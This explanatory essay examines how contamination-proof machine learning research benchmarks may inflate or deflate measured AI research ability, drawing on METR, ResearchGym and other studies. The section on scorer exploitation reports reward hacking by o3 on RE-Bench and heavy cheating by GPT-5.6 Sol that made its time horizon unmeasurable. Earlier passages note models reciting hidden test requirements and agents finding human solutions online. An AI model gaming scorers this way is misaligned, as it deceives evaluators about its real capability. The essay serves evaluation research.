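# Do contamination-proof machine learning research tasks overestimate or underestimate AI research ability?

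## What the tasks are and what it means for them to mislead

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn from data, and large language models are its best-known products. Researchers now test whether these models can do machine learning research themselves. They run the models as agents, which means in a loop with tools such as a code editor, a terminal and sometimes the web, so that a model can write a program, run it, read the output and try again. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research, and that there is little evidence on whether they can.

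Much of that evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A benchmark score is a poor guide if a task's solution is in the model's training data or the agent can find it during the test. Evaluators call this contamination, and to avoid it they build or choose tasks that have no public solution. As a side effect, the makers of these contamination-proof tasks tend to write clean instructions, set short time limits and make sure that a solution exists, all of which can make an agent look better than it would in a real research project. They may also withhold literature, use unfamiliar setups and leave out background, which can make it look worse. It is not obvious whether the scores are too high or too low on balance, and the answer depends on what one wants them to predict.

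### How solutions leak into tests

Language models learn from so much text that it is hard to verify that no test questions are in it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found unusually direct evidence of such leaks by testing four base models, which have completed the first stage of training but have not yet been tuned to follow instructions. The paper gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some of the models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers, although none of that text was in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, along with the reference code, and even repeated a typing error in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

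Counting every leaked example as wrong lowered the DeepSeek model's average over 20 benchmarks by 1.5 points and the ERNIE model's by 16.6. This correction is severe because a model may well be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. But only exact matches counted as leaks, so looser recall was missed.

Agents show signs of the same thing. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, one task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but gives no vocal ranges. When prompted to list its instructions, the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden tests check. During ordinary work, it mentioned such hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on one. Memory can also mislead an agent. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker in which Kimi K3.1 kept following a remembered rule after the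 auditors had changed the task to contradict it.

An agent with web access can look up the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that search the web over many steps, mostly on medical examination questions. In one older question set, MedMCQA, the agents' searches turned up answers to nearly a quarter of the questions, but the largest score inflation reported in the paper is only 4%. Examination questions circulate on revision websites and forums in a way that solutions to research problems do not, so the 4% figure is weak evidence about machine learning tasks.

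For those tasks, the usual worry concerns Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. MLE-bench, a widely used benchmark, consists of 75 of them. *AgentGA* (2026) points out that several Kaggle competitions have public forums and archived winning solutions that are older than the training cutoff of the models under test (the date at which their training data ends). It is uncertain how much this helps the models. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares the code that one agent wrote for 30 public Kaggle tasks with 1,350 real solutions to them, and the similarities looked like those between independently written programs. That is real evidence against copying, but an agent that remembers which type of model won a competition can write entirely new code and still have a head start.

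Solutions can also reach a model through the software around it. Some systems carry a library of lessons from past competitions, and keeping the target task out of that library is hard. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) gives the example of the first and second AI Mathematical Olympiad progress prizes. If a system excludes the first competition from its library by name, the second remains, and one of the second competition's gold-medal programs reuses code from the first's winning solution. Concern about the fairness of such practices is one reason the MLE-bench leaderboard has paused new submissions.

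### How test makers avoid contamination

The most thorough protection against contamination is to invent the task. Someone with research experience writes a problem that nobody has worked on and keeps the solution private. This is slow and expensive, and the resulting collections are small. The protection is also only partial, because published techniques can still solve an invented problem and the problem may leak once many people have run it.

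Evaluators can save work by taking tasks from papers that appeared after the model's training data ended, because someone has already done the hard work of finding a problem with a good answer. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) does this with five conference papers from 2025. However, the protection is temporary, because a model with a later cutoff may have been trained on the papers. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, the only durable remedy is therefore for evaluators to build tests after the cutoff and keep refreshing them.

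Evaluators can also use a question whose answer exists but is not yet public. Kirgis and colleagues did this with two unpublished papers, whose authors then graded the agents' work.

Another strategy is to accept that known solutions are public and give them to the agent at the start. In every task of *MLS-Bench*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) include the strongest established method they could reproduce, as a baseline for the agent to beat. An agent that only remembers a known method is therefore unlikely to score well. They also switched off web search in their main experiments. This design gives the agent knowledge that other test makers withhold, so the agent has to improve on a good method rather than find one.

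### The parts of a task

Suppose, for example, that a test maker sets the task of training a small language model without changing any of its ten million weights more than fifty times. Weights are the numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned, and training ordinarily changes each one many thousands of times. The rule has no practical use, so probably nobody has published a good way to work within it.

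The *instructions* state the goal, the rule and the way of scoring. The *starting code* is a working training program that changes all the weights fifty times and then stops. It obeys the rule but produces a bad model. The *limits* are eight hours and one graphics processor, with no web access. The *scorer* is a program that counts the changes to each weight, rejects any submission that breaks the rule, and measures the model's loss on text that the agent has never seen. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The test maker also has a *reference solution*, which trains the weights in groups, one after another, so that learning continues after the first group has used up its fifty changes.

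Say that the starting code reaches a loss of 6.0 and the reference solution 4.0. The test maker can then put every submission on a common scale:

score = (starting loss − agent's loss) / (starting loss − reference loss)

An agent that reaches 4.6 scores (6.0 − 4.6) / (6.0 − 4.0) = 0.7, meaning it achieved 70% of the improvement that the test maker's reference solution did. A good researcher might achieve more or less than the reference solution, so the score doesn't measure agents against a good researcher. A weak reference solution would make every agent look better, and an agent that beats the reference scores above 1.

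The reference solution is also used to check the task itself. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends one for each task because it proves that the task is solvable and that the scorer works. According to the guide, if a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the agent is only given problems that have a solution.

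Real tasks add further safeguards. MLS-Bench has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. Each consists of a research question, a codebase that the agent may edit only in certain regions, at least three human-designed baselines, and at least three settings in which the new method has to work. In tasks about model architecture, a cap on model size stops the agent from winning with a bigger model. Lyu and colleagues assign 0 to the worst baseline and 0.5 to the best, and they combine scores across settings with a geometric mean, which penalizes a method for failing in any one setting. A method that scores 0.9 in one setting and 0.1 in another gets 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

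RE-Bench is an early and much-cited set of this kind, with seven hand-made research-engineering tasks scored by a program. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes them as open-ended environments in which agents and human experts compete under different time budgets, with agents scored by the best of k attempts ("best-of-k"). The tasks are open-ended only in that the agent is free to choose its method. The problem and the measure of success are fixed, and Kirgis and colleagues accordingly list RE-Bench among the automatically verifiable tests. Garikaparthi and colleagues' benchmark overview lists time limits of 8 to 32 hours and 640 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than most academic groups have to spare, and gives RE-Bench only a middling mark for protection against contamination.

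### Scaffolds, human baselines and time horizons

A language model needs a scaffold, also called a harness, to attempt such a task. This is the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. As Anthropic notes, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. A low score may therefore reflect a poor scaffold, and a developer can raise the score by improving the scaffold without changing the model.

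A score also needs a comparison, usually a human baseline, which is the result people achieve on the same task. *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents try to replicate published machine learning papers, recruited eight people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning. It gave them instructions close to those for the agents, logged their working hours and graded snapshots of their work along the way. The agent, built on OpenAI's o1 model, was ahead in the early hours, but the humans overtook it after 24 hours, having apparently spent the beginning reading the paper. Although o1 is long out of date, the result still shows that whether humans or agents score higher can depend on how long they have worked when the scores are compared.

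The human experts in RE-Bench were told to get the best score they could in eight hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, uses six of the seven RE-Bench tasks and sets the pass mark for agents at the mean score of the experts who worked for seven to nine hours. The experts had access to AI tools, and METR acknowledges that this may have raised their scores, which would make the pass mark harder for agents to reach.

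METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If a model completes 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person one hour, 50% of those that take four hours and 20% of those that take sixteen, its 50% time horizon is four hours. The agent may need ten minutes or two days to do a four-hour task, because the horizon measures difficulty by human working time. Any oddities in the human timings also affect it. For instance, all six RE-Bench tasks count as eight hours long because eight hours was the time limit.

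### Which stages of research the task supplies

A researcher who starts a project has no instructions, scorer or reference solution. They work through several stages, often more than once and not always in order. Here is how the fifty-changes task handles each stage.

| Stage of research | What the researcher has to do | In the invented task |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Decide which problem deserves months of work | Supplied by the instructions |
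| Forming hypotheses | Propose ideas that might explain or solve it | Left to the agent |
| Designing experiments | Decide which data, measures and comparisons would settle the matter | Largely supplied; the agent picks only which variants to try |
| Engineering | Write, run and repair the code | Left to the agent, with working code to begin from |
| Judging results | Decide whether the evidence holds and the answer is good enough | Largely supplied by the scorer |
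| Writing | Explain the work and defend it | Not part of the task |

Engineering is the only stage the agent has to carry out more or less in full. It must also come up with ideas, but it can test each one against the scorer within minutes and keep whatever lowers the loss, so a bad idea wastes little time. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent cannot use a metric to improve step by step in this way when it has to choose candidate hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise that an approach has failed and start again.

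The stages of research a test covers affect how capable agents appear, because agents are better at some stages than others. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) built the 75 tasks in *ARE-bench* from recorded working sessions of real researchers and sorted the tasks into seven stages: survey, design, data and environment, code, execution, analysis and writing. Design and execution were among the three hardest stages for all seven leading models they tested. The gap between the best and worst model was about 36 points on design and 37 on execution, compared with 15 on data and environment, the easiest stage. Kimi-K3 came third on code and last on writing. Lyu and colleagues see similar unevenness within a single task, where agents tune an existing method more easily than they invent a new one.

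### Overestimating and underestimating what?

The fifty-changes task is still a good test for an employer who wants to know whether an agent can take over programming work from a research team, but not for a forecaster who wants to know whether the agent could run the project alone, because the task supplies the question and the measure of success. The employer and the forecaster have different target abilities, meaning the real-world performance they want the score to predict. A score overestimates if it is higher than the agent's performance at the target and underestimates if it is lower, so the same score can be too high for one target and too low for another. Inflation occurs when a feature of the task pushes the score up relative to the target, and deflation occurs when a feature pushes it down.

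Psychologists have long studied this problem as construct validity, the degree to which a test score is evidence for a claim about the thing one cares about. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only about 53% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. The review covers publications up to 2024 and language models in general, so it provides background but does not assess today's research tasks.

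*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides the inference from a benchmark score to a claim about ability into three steps. The first, generalisation, is the inference that the model would do as well on new items of the same kind. This requires, among other conditions, that the test items be independent of the model. The second, extrapolation, goes from one benchmark to related benchmarks. The third, conceptualisation, goes from benchmarks to the ability itself and requires that the test capture the essential aspects of that ability. Contamination breaks generalisation because the model has already seen the items. A contamination-proof task repairs that step but does not strengthen the other two, and it weakens them if the unusual rule that kept the solution off the internet also makes the task unlike real research.

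A calculation with invented numbers shows how a single score can err in both directions. Suppose an open-ended project has three parts that matter, namely choosing a good direction, completing the engineering and judging the result correctly. An agent manages them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. Assume that the stages are independent, so that success at one makes success at another neither more nor less likely. The agent then finishes

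0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.18

or 18% of open projects. Now give it a contamination-proof test. The test supplies the direction and the judgment, so the agent cannot fail at either. But the test also withholds context that an engineer on a real project would have, such as notes, colleagues and earlier code, and this cuts its chance of completing the engineering from 0.9 to 0.6. The agent scores 60%.

The 60% score overstates this agent's open-ended research ability by more than a factor of three and understates its engineering ability by 30 points. Supplying direction and judgment multiplies the score by 1 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 5, and withholding context multiplies it by 0.6 / 0.9, or two thirds. Together they multiply it by 3.3, the ratio of 60 to 18. The test would underestimate the agent's open-ended research ability only if the missing context pushed its engineering score below 18%.

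The assumption of independence is doubtful, because an agent that has picked a good direction may well get clearer results, which are easier to judge. Without the assumption, the share of finished projects could be anywhere from 0 to 40%, since the agent cannot finish more projects than it judges correctly. The test score is too high even at 40%, so in this example only the size of the error depends on the assumption.

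The error discussed so far affects how high or low models score. Many readers of benchmarks care more about how models rank, and a test can get every score wrong but still rank the models correctly. For example, Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, a famous set of labelled photographs, using the original procedure. Models did roughly 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their order stayed the same.

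Agents' strengths differ from stage to stage, so the test can rank them in the wrong order. A second invented agent chooses a good direction with probability 0.3, completes the engineering with probability 0.95 and judges correctly with probability 0.3. It finishes about 9% of open projects, half as many as the first agent. But if it copes slightly better with missing context and completes 70% of the engineering on the test, it scores higher than the first agent there.

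ARE-bench shows how a narrow check can hide differences between models. Lin and colleagues graded the same work by three models twice. When they checked only the explicit deliverables and general good practice, all three passed about 69% of the tasks. When they also checked requirements that came from earlier decisions in the project and from the files already there, the pass rates fell to 40.0%, 31.6% and 28.4%. Part of that fall is automatic, because an agent must meet every requirement to pass a task, so adding requirements can only lower the rate. It is more informative that the rates fell by different amounts. The gap between DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 grew from 0.4 to 11.6 percentage points, so the narrower check had almost completely hidden it. Contamination can do more harm by changing the models' ranking. In the study of leaked test questions, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest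 average of the four models before the correction and the lowest after it.

The *trend* in scores can also be wrong, which matters most to anyone who extrapolates from past scores. Suppose the developers of the first agent improve its choice of direction and its judgment to 0.9 each and leave its engineering alone. It now finishes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of open projects, four times as many as before. It still scores 60% on the test, because the test doesn't measure the two abilities that improved. Anyone who followed only the test would conclude that the agent had not improved, and the score that used to greatly overestimate its success on open-ended research would now underestimate it.

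## Clean specifications and automatic scoring

Researchers may spend weeks improving a measure before they notice that it doesn't affect anything they care about. The agent doesn't face this risk in the fifty-changes task, because the test maker has already chosen the measure.

Most tests of agents have clean specifications and automatic scoring by design. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks used to measure time horizons as self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a program can check. This makes them fair to people and agents new to the project. But METR calls them much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work, and it found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original set.

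### How a fixed metric raises scores

Besides setting the goal, a metric gives the agent something to try its ideas against. Suppose that one in ten of an agent's ideas for the fifty-changes task would work. If it had to commit to a single idea, it would succeed 10% of the time. If it can run twenty unrelated ideas through the scorer, the chance that at least one of them works is

1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88

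or 88%. The ideas are no better than before, but the agent no longer needs to know which of them are good. In an open-ended project it could also run twenty experiments, but it would have to decide for itself which result was a success, and an agent with poor judgment might well pick a failure.

Luck also raises the score slightly. Suppose twenty variants of a program all have a true loss of 4.6, but the scorer measures each on a limited sample of text, so a typical reading is off by 0.05. The best of the twenty readings will be about 4.51 on average. On the scale from the previous section, that gives the agent 0.75 instead of 0.70. Test makers can remove this error by grading the final submission on fresh text, but the agent still benefits from having used the scorer to choose among its ideas.

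A human baseline probably cancels only part of the inflation. People who take the same test have the same scorer, but agents can try more ideas in the same time. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks the agents complete. This advantage shrinks on machine learning tasks where every trial needs a long training run, because the run takes equally long for people and agents.

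The metric also covers only some of the qualities that matter. A program that lowers the loss but is too tangled for a colleague to build on scores the same as a tidy one. Training may widen the gap between measured and unmeasured qualities. Developers now train models heavily by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model attempts each task many times and the program rewards the successes, so models get the most practice at work that automatic scorers reward. METR suspected that this makes agents look more useful than they are, and tested the idea on ordinary software, where it could also grade the same code against a real project's standards.

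### Code that passes the tests but is not ready to use

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, used 18 issues, which are requests for repairs or new features, from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. The projects' maintainers, who look after the code and decide what goes into it, had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to complete each one, and 1.3 hours on average. One issue asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. It gave the function's name and three arguments, and linked to related code in the same project. METR reviewed all the issues and judged that an agent could solve them without private knowledge.

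The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a basic scaffold. It worked in a ready-made copy of each project but could not see the original human author's tests. Its code passed all of those tests in 38% of attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 points either way. On METR's usual tasks, the same model succeeded about half the time on work that took a skilled person an hour. So the issues were not unusually hard for it, at least under automatic scoring.

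METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that a maintainer could not merge any of them into the project without substantial extra work. Every submission had at least three of the five kinds of problem the reviewers looked for.

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Important parts lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
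| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors of formatting or typing | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Except for problems with the core function, the problems were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed them. In this small sample, passing the tests was almost no indication of whether the agent had met the project's other standards.

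The submissions that passed were still useful, because METR estimated that a person could make them ready to merge in 26 minutes on average, a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole job. Each would need at least 15 minutes of work. The average for all 15 submissions, including the ones that failed, was 42 minutes. METR calls these estimates very rough. They came from its own reviewers, who compared the agent's code with the human solution but had not written that solution. METR still thought the need for such repairs helped explain why experienced developers had worked more slowly with AI tools in its earlier trial.

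The figure of zero out of 15 is weaker evidence than it appears. Eleven of the submissions failed the tests, so only four help show whether the tests are too generous. Even if half of all passing submissions deserved merging, there would be a one in 16 chance that none of the four did. The two projects are also large and mature, with stricter rules on documentation and formatting than most software has. METR spent only a few hours on the agent's instructions, and notes that project-specific prompts with good examples might help to close the gap.

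There was also a small case of contamination. In several attempts, the agent found the human author's solution on GitHub, which hosts the projects, so METR had to exclude those attempts.

### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026 METR published a larger study that fixes several of these weaknesses. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 software projects in which a program grades each solution by running tests. Four active maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, for 95 of the issues. The patches came from five models: Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch, although they could sometimes have guessed. It asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

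Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Without this control, a reader would blame the agents for rejections caused by strict or inconsistent reviewing.

METR used the control to adjust the scores. Its published results imply that, averaged over the five models, the agents passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and that maintainers would have merged a solution on about 23%. The raw gap is 35 points. But the automatic scorer accepts all the human patches, and the maintainers accept only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each rate by the rate at which the same judge accepts human work:

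automatic scorer: 58% / 1.00 = 58%

maintainers: 23% / 0.68 = 34%

The gap is 24 points (24.2 in METR's calculation, with a standard error of 2.7). METR describes this as maintainers rejecting roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, but based on the averages above, the share is closer to four in ten.

The division assumes that maintainers reject good patches equally often whether a human or an agent wrote them. It also depends on a sample of only 47 human patches, and METR did not include the uncertainty from that sample in its error bars. The maintainers' true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The standard error therefore understates the uncertainty about the gap's size, but the gap is sizeable across the whole range.

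METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. This would overstate how much automatic scoring inflates results if the tests often failed good code, so METR had maintainers review 31 of the failed patches, covering 27 issues. They found a wrongly failed patch for only one issue. This suggests the assumption was reasonable for this benchmark, whose makers had screened out many unfair tests, but it may not hold for others. Tests that require a particular function name or the exact wording of an error message can fail correct code, which lowers scores.

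METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of satisfying a maintainer. It notes that they had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises the code. It also thinks that better prompting could probably fix many of the style and quality problems. So the scores clearly overestimate how much finished work these agents delivered in one unsupervised attempt, but may not overestimate what they could have delivered with a reviewer's help.

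The choice of judge matters even more when METR converts the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about 50 minutes when tests score its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers do. A moderate drop in success can shorten the horizon this much because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If success falls by 10 percentage points each time task length doubles, a drop of 25 points at every length shortens the 50% horizon by two and a half doublings, a factor of almost six. METR warns that these horizons are unstable because most issues in the benchmark take people a similar amount of time, but it considers the large difference between the two judges robust.

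It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 points a year, which would mean that automatic scoring increasingly exaggerates progress. But the standard error is 5.5 points, and METR treats the result as weak evidence. When METR included only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On the issues from one project, scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test scores.

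Maintainers' decisions are also an imperfect measure. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied changes that coding agents had submitted to make programs run faster. Maintainers were no more likely to merge a change that came with a test, and most of the tests they did merge also passed on the old, slow code, so those tests could not have shown that the change worked. Their decisions also seem to depend on who submits the code. In five projects in early 2025, 61% of human submissions that no outside reviewer had approved were merged, compared with 12% of agents' submissions. METR's maintainers did not know who wrote the code, which should have reduced this kind of bias, but a merge decision still depends on a project's habits as well as on the code.

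### Newer agents and stricter graders

All the models in the two METR studies date from 2025 or earlier. The closest newer evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which sells a coding agent and so has a commercial interest in the subject. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks for which more than 20 maintainers wrote down what they would require before merging a solution. Tests and a language model grade each solution, which gets zero if it breaks any essential requirement. The instructions are a third as long as those of a comparable benchmark, so the agent has to work out more of what the maintainer wants.

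In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is identical, so no test of the program's present behaviour could have caught this. The maintainer counts it as a reason to reject the code because, if someone later changed where the function sends its text, the remaining lines would still go to the old place.

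When FrontierCode appeared in June 2026, Opus 4.8 was the best model, scoring 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. By early October, LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*, a third-party copy of Cognition's data, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6 on the hardest 100. The two scores on the hardest 100 are only roughly comparable, because the October figure is for version 1.1 of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that this version gives zero to runs that used the internet unfairly. The rise suggests that maintainers' standards are not a lasting barrier to agents. But FrontierCode combines correctness and quality in one score, so it cannot show whether the gap METR measured between passing tests and satisfying maintainers has narrowed.

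### What carries over to research

Much of what the maintainers objected to would not matter in research. A researcher who writes a program for one experiment and then throws it away does not need complete documentation or consistent formatting. Subtracting 24 points from an agent's score on machine learning tasks would therefore be a mistake.

Two of METR's findings are more relevant. Some patches that passed the tests still did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, and such errors are at least as harmful in an experiment as in a product. In the August study, passing the tests was associated with a working core function but not with the other qualities the project required. Research metrics also tend to leave out important qualities, such as whether the comparison with older methods was fair, whether the result holds when someone repeats the experiment, and whether anyone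 knows why the method works.

Suppose an agent reaches a loss of 4.6 on the fifty-changes task by combining twelve tricks. To find out which tricks matter, a researcher would remove them one at a time and retrain the model each time. This takes twelve more training runs and does not lower the loss. An agent that optimizes only for its score should skip these runs, and it will score the same as an agent that understands its own result. A scorer that measures only loss cannot detect that understanding, though people can judge qualities like this directly, as paper authors did when they graded agents' work for Kirgis and colleagues.

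The inflation could therefore be larger in research than in software, where the standards are written down and a maintainer can check them in one sitting. It could also be smaller, because some research engineering consists of improving one number, such as making a training program run faster without changing its result. In those cases, the metric measures most of what matters. Test makers can also build some of the missing qualities into the score, as Lyu and colleagues do when they require a method to work in several settings.

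METR's two software studies also do not measure any score inflation from repeated trials. Their tests were hidden or ran only after the agent had finished, so agents could not improve their code step by step against the final score. Many machine learning tasks let agents do this, and any inflation it causes adds to the inflation from unmeasured qualities.

### When agents exploit the scorer

An agent that can see how a program computes its score may find a way to raise the score without doing the task. This behavior, called reward hacking, is an old problem in reinforcement learning. NIST, the US government's standards institute, notes that developers have to design training tasks carefully so that models do not learn to exploit loopholes.

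Machine learning research tasks seem particularly prone to reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 exploited the scorer more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, as on HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually did so in every run METR generated. METR suggests this happened because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have drawn the model's attention to the possibility. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used a different scaffold, so METR could not be sure of the cause.

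If nobody notices an exploit, it counts as a success and inflates the score. If the evaluators notice it, they have to decide how to score the run, and their decision can change the result substantially. Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task without cheating three times, fails without cheating three times, and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluators discard the four runs with cheating.

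In June, METR (2026) ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model gains from bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. Sol's estimated 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which it detected cheating.

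| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the highest figure would mean Sol could do almost seven weeks of full-time work. The lowest puts it roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and its tasks are also too short to give reliable horizons above 16 hours.

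Counting cheating as success is the hardest of the three rules to defend, because it credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs is neutral only if the model would otherwise have solved those tasks as often as it solved the rest, which is unlikely if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. Discarding also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which partly explains the very wide confidence interval.

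Counting cheating as failure is the safest way to avoid crediting a model with work it has not shown it can do. But it can underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been there. It can also overestimate the model, because METR looks for suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and human reviewers, and any exploit they all miss is counted as a success. METR therefore used the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI shared with it to conclude that Sol was probably not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks.

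METR believes that the amount of cheating also depends on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task, and a small informal experiment supports this. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports ten runs of o3 on a single RE-Bench task, and a language model judge found reward hacking in all ten. Clearer instructions did not help, but an instruction that described the situation differently cut the number to three. If cheating counts as failure, the first ten runs would all score zero, while seven of the later runs could have earned credit, even though the model and the task were the same.

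## Short time limits and the guarantee that a solution exists

The fifty-changes task gives an agent eight hours to work on a problem that the test maker has already solved. Real projects can take months, and nobody knows at the start whether they will work. The short limit lets the agent avoid most of the work of managing a long project, and because a solution is guaranteed to exist, the agent doesn't have to decide when to give up. Both conditions probably raise scores, but by very different amounts.

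### What a few hours leave out

An agent with eight hours and one graphics processor hardly needs a plan, because a failed idea wastes little time. A researcher with three months and a fixed share of a computing cluster has to decide how much time and computing power to give each idea based on only a few small runs, and a bad decision can waste weeks. They also have to remember in week ten a restriction a colleague mentioned in week one. A short task may fit into a model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. In a long project, the scaffold has to replace earlier work with summaries, which may omit the restriction.

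Short tasks also reveal little about whether an agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake per 40 hours of work on average, at random moments, and each mistake ruins the project unless the agent notices it. The chance of working t hours without a mistake is e^(−t/40). If the agent catches nine mistakes in ten, it makes a project-ruining mistake only once per 400 hours on average.

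| | Completes an 8-hour task | Completes a 200-hour project |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that never notices its mistakes | 82% | 0.7% |
| Agent that catches nine in ten | 98% | 61% |

The eight-hour test separates the two agents by only 16 points, although one of them is useless for a long project.

*A First Proof Sprint* (2026) describes AI agents failing to recover from an unproductive approach on their own. The agents worked on First Proof, a collection of problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but had not published. On one problem, they spent eight hours on the same approach. After a coaching intervention made them list other ways to look at the problem, they found an elementary proof within fifteen minutes. Without the intervention, they might have continued in the same way for days.

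### Twelve hours in ResearchGym

ResearchGym tested agents with a somewhat longer time limit. Garikaparthi and colleagues took the code of five papers from 2025, on subjects such as reinforcement learning and finding images that match a text. They removed each paper's new method but kept the data, the older methods and the scorer. The five tasks have 39 sub-tasks, most of which test the agent's method on another dataset or in another setting. An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run.

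The agent improved on the strongest baseline in one of the 15 runs, or 6.7%, and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. These are poor results for clean tasks with a scorer that the agent could call at any time. Each task was also known to have a solution, because Garikaparthi and colleagues had put the original methods back into the code and come close to the published scores. So a test can produce low scores even when it has features that inflate them. The 6.7% may even overestimate how often this agent would succeed in a project that lasted months and had no scorer.

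The 12-hour limit does not seem to have lowered the scores. The agent's progress usually levelled off after about nine hours, and when Garikaparthi and colleagues resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and another $10, the results did not improve. The agent spent most of the extra time on retries.

A lack of good ideas doesn't fully explain the failures either. In some runs, the agent received a short description of the idea behind the withheld method but still did not beat the baselines. On the reinforcement learning task, the hint suggested training on artificial data from a generator. The agent understood the hint, but its generator never produced any data. The agent kept predicting better results and finished with an average return of 71, compared with 3,395 for the baseline.

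Another agent, Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Opus 4.5, checked six times a log file that had not changed for about eight hours. It noticed the old timestamp but guessed that the output was delayed, and kept waiting for a training run that had crashed. An agent that makes mistakes like these loses half a day on a short task and could lose far more on a long one.

The one successful run was impressive on only one of the two versions of the measure used to score it. The task was to identify which parts of a time series had driven a model's prediction. On one version, the agent's new method scored 0.589, ahead of the 0.463 of the human solution, which came from a paper that a leading conference had singled out. On the other, the method scored 0.525, below both the human solution's 0.602 and the baseline's 0.573. The 11.5% improvement over the baseline that Garikaparthi and colleagues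 report is the average of a large gain on the first version and a loss on the second.

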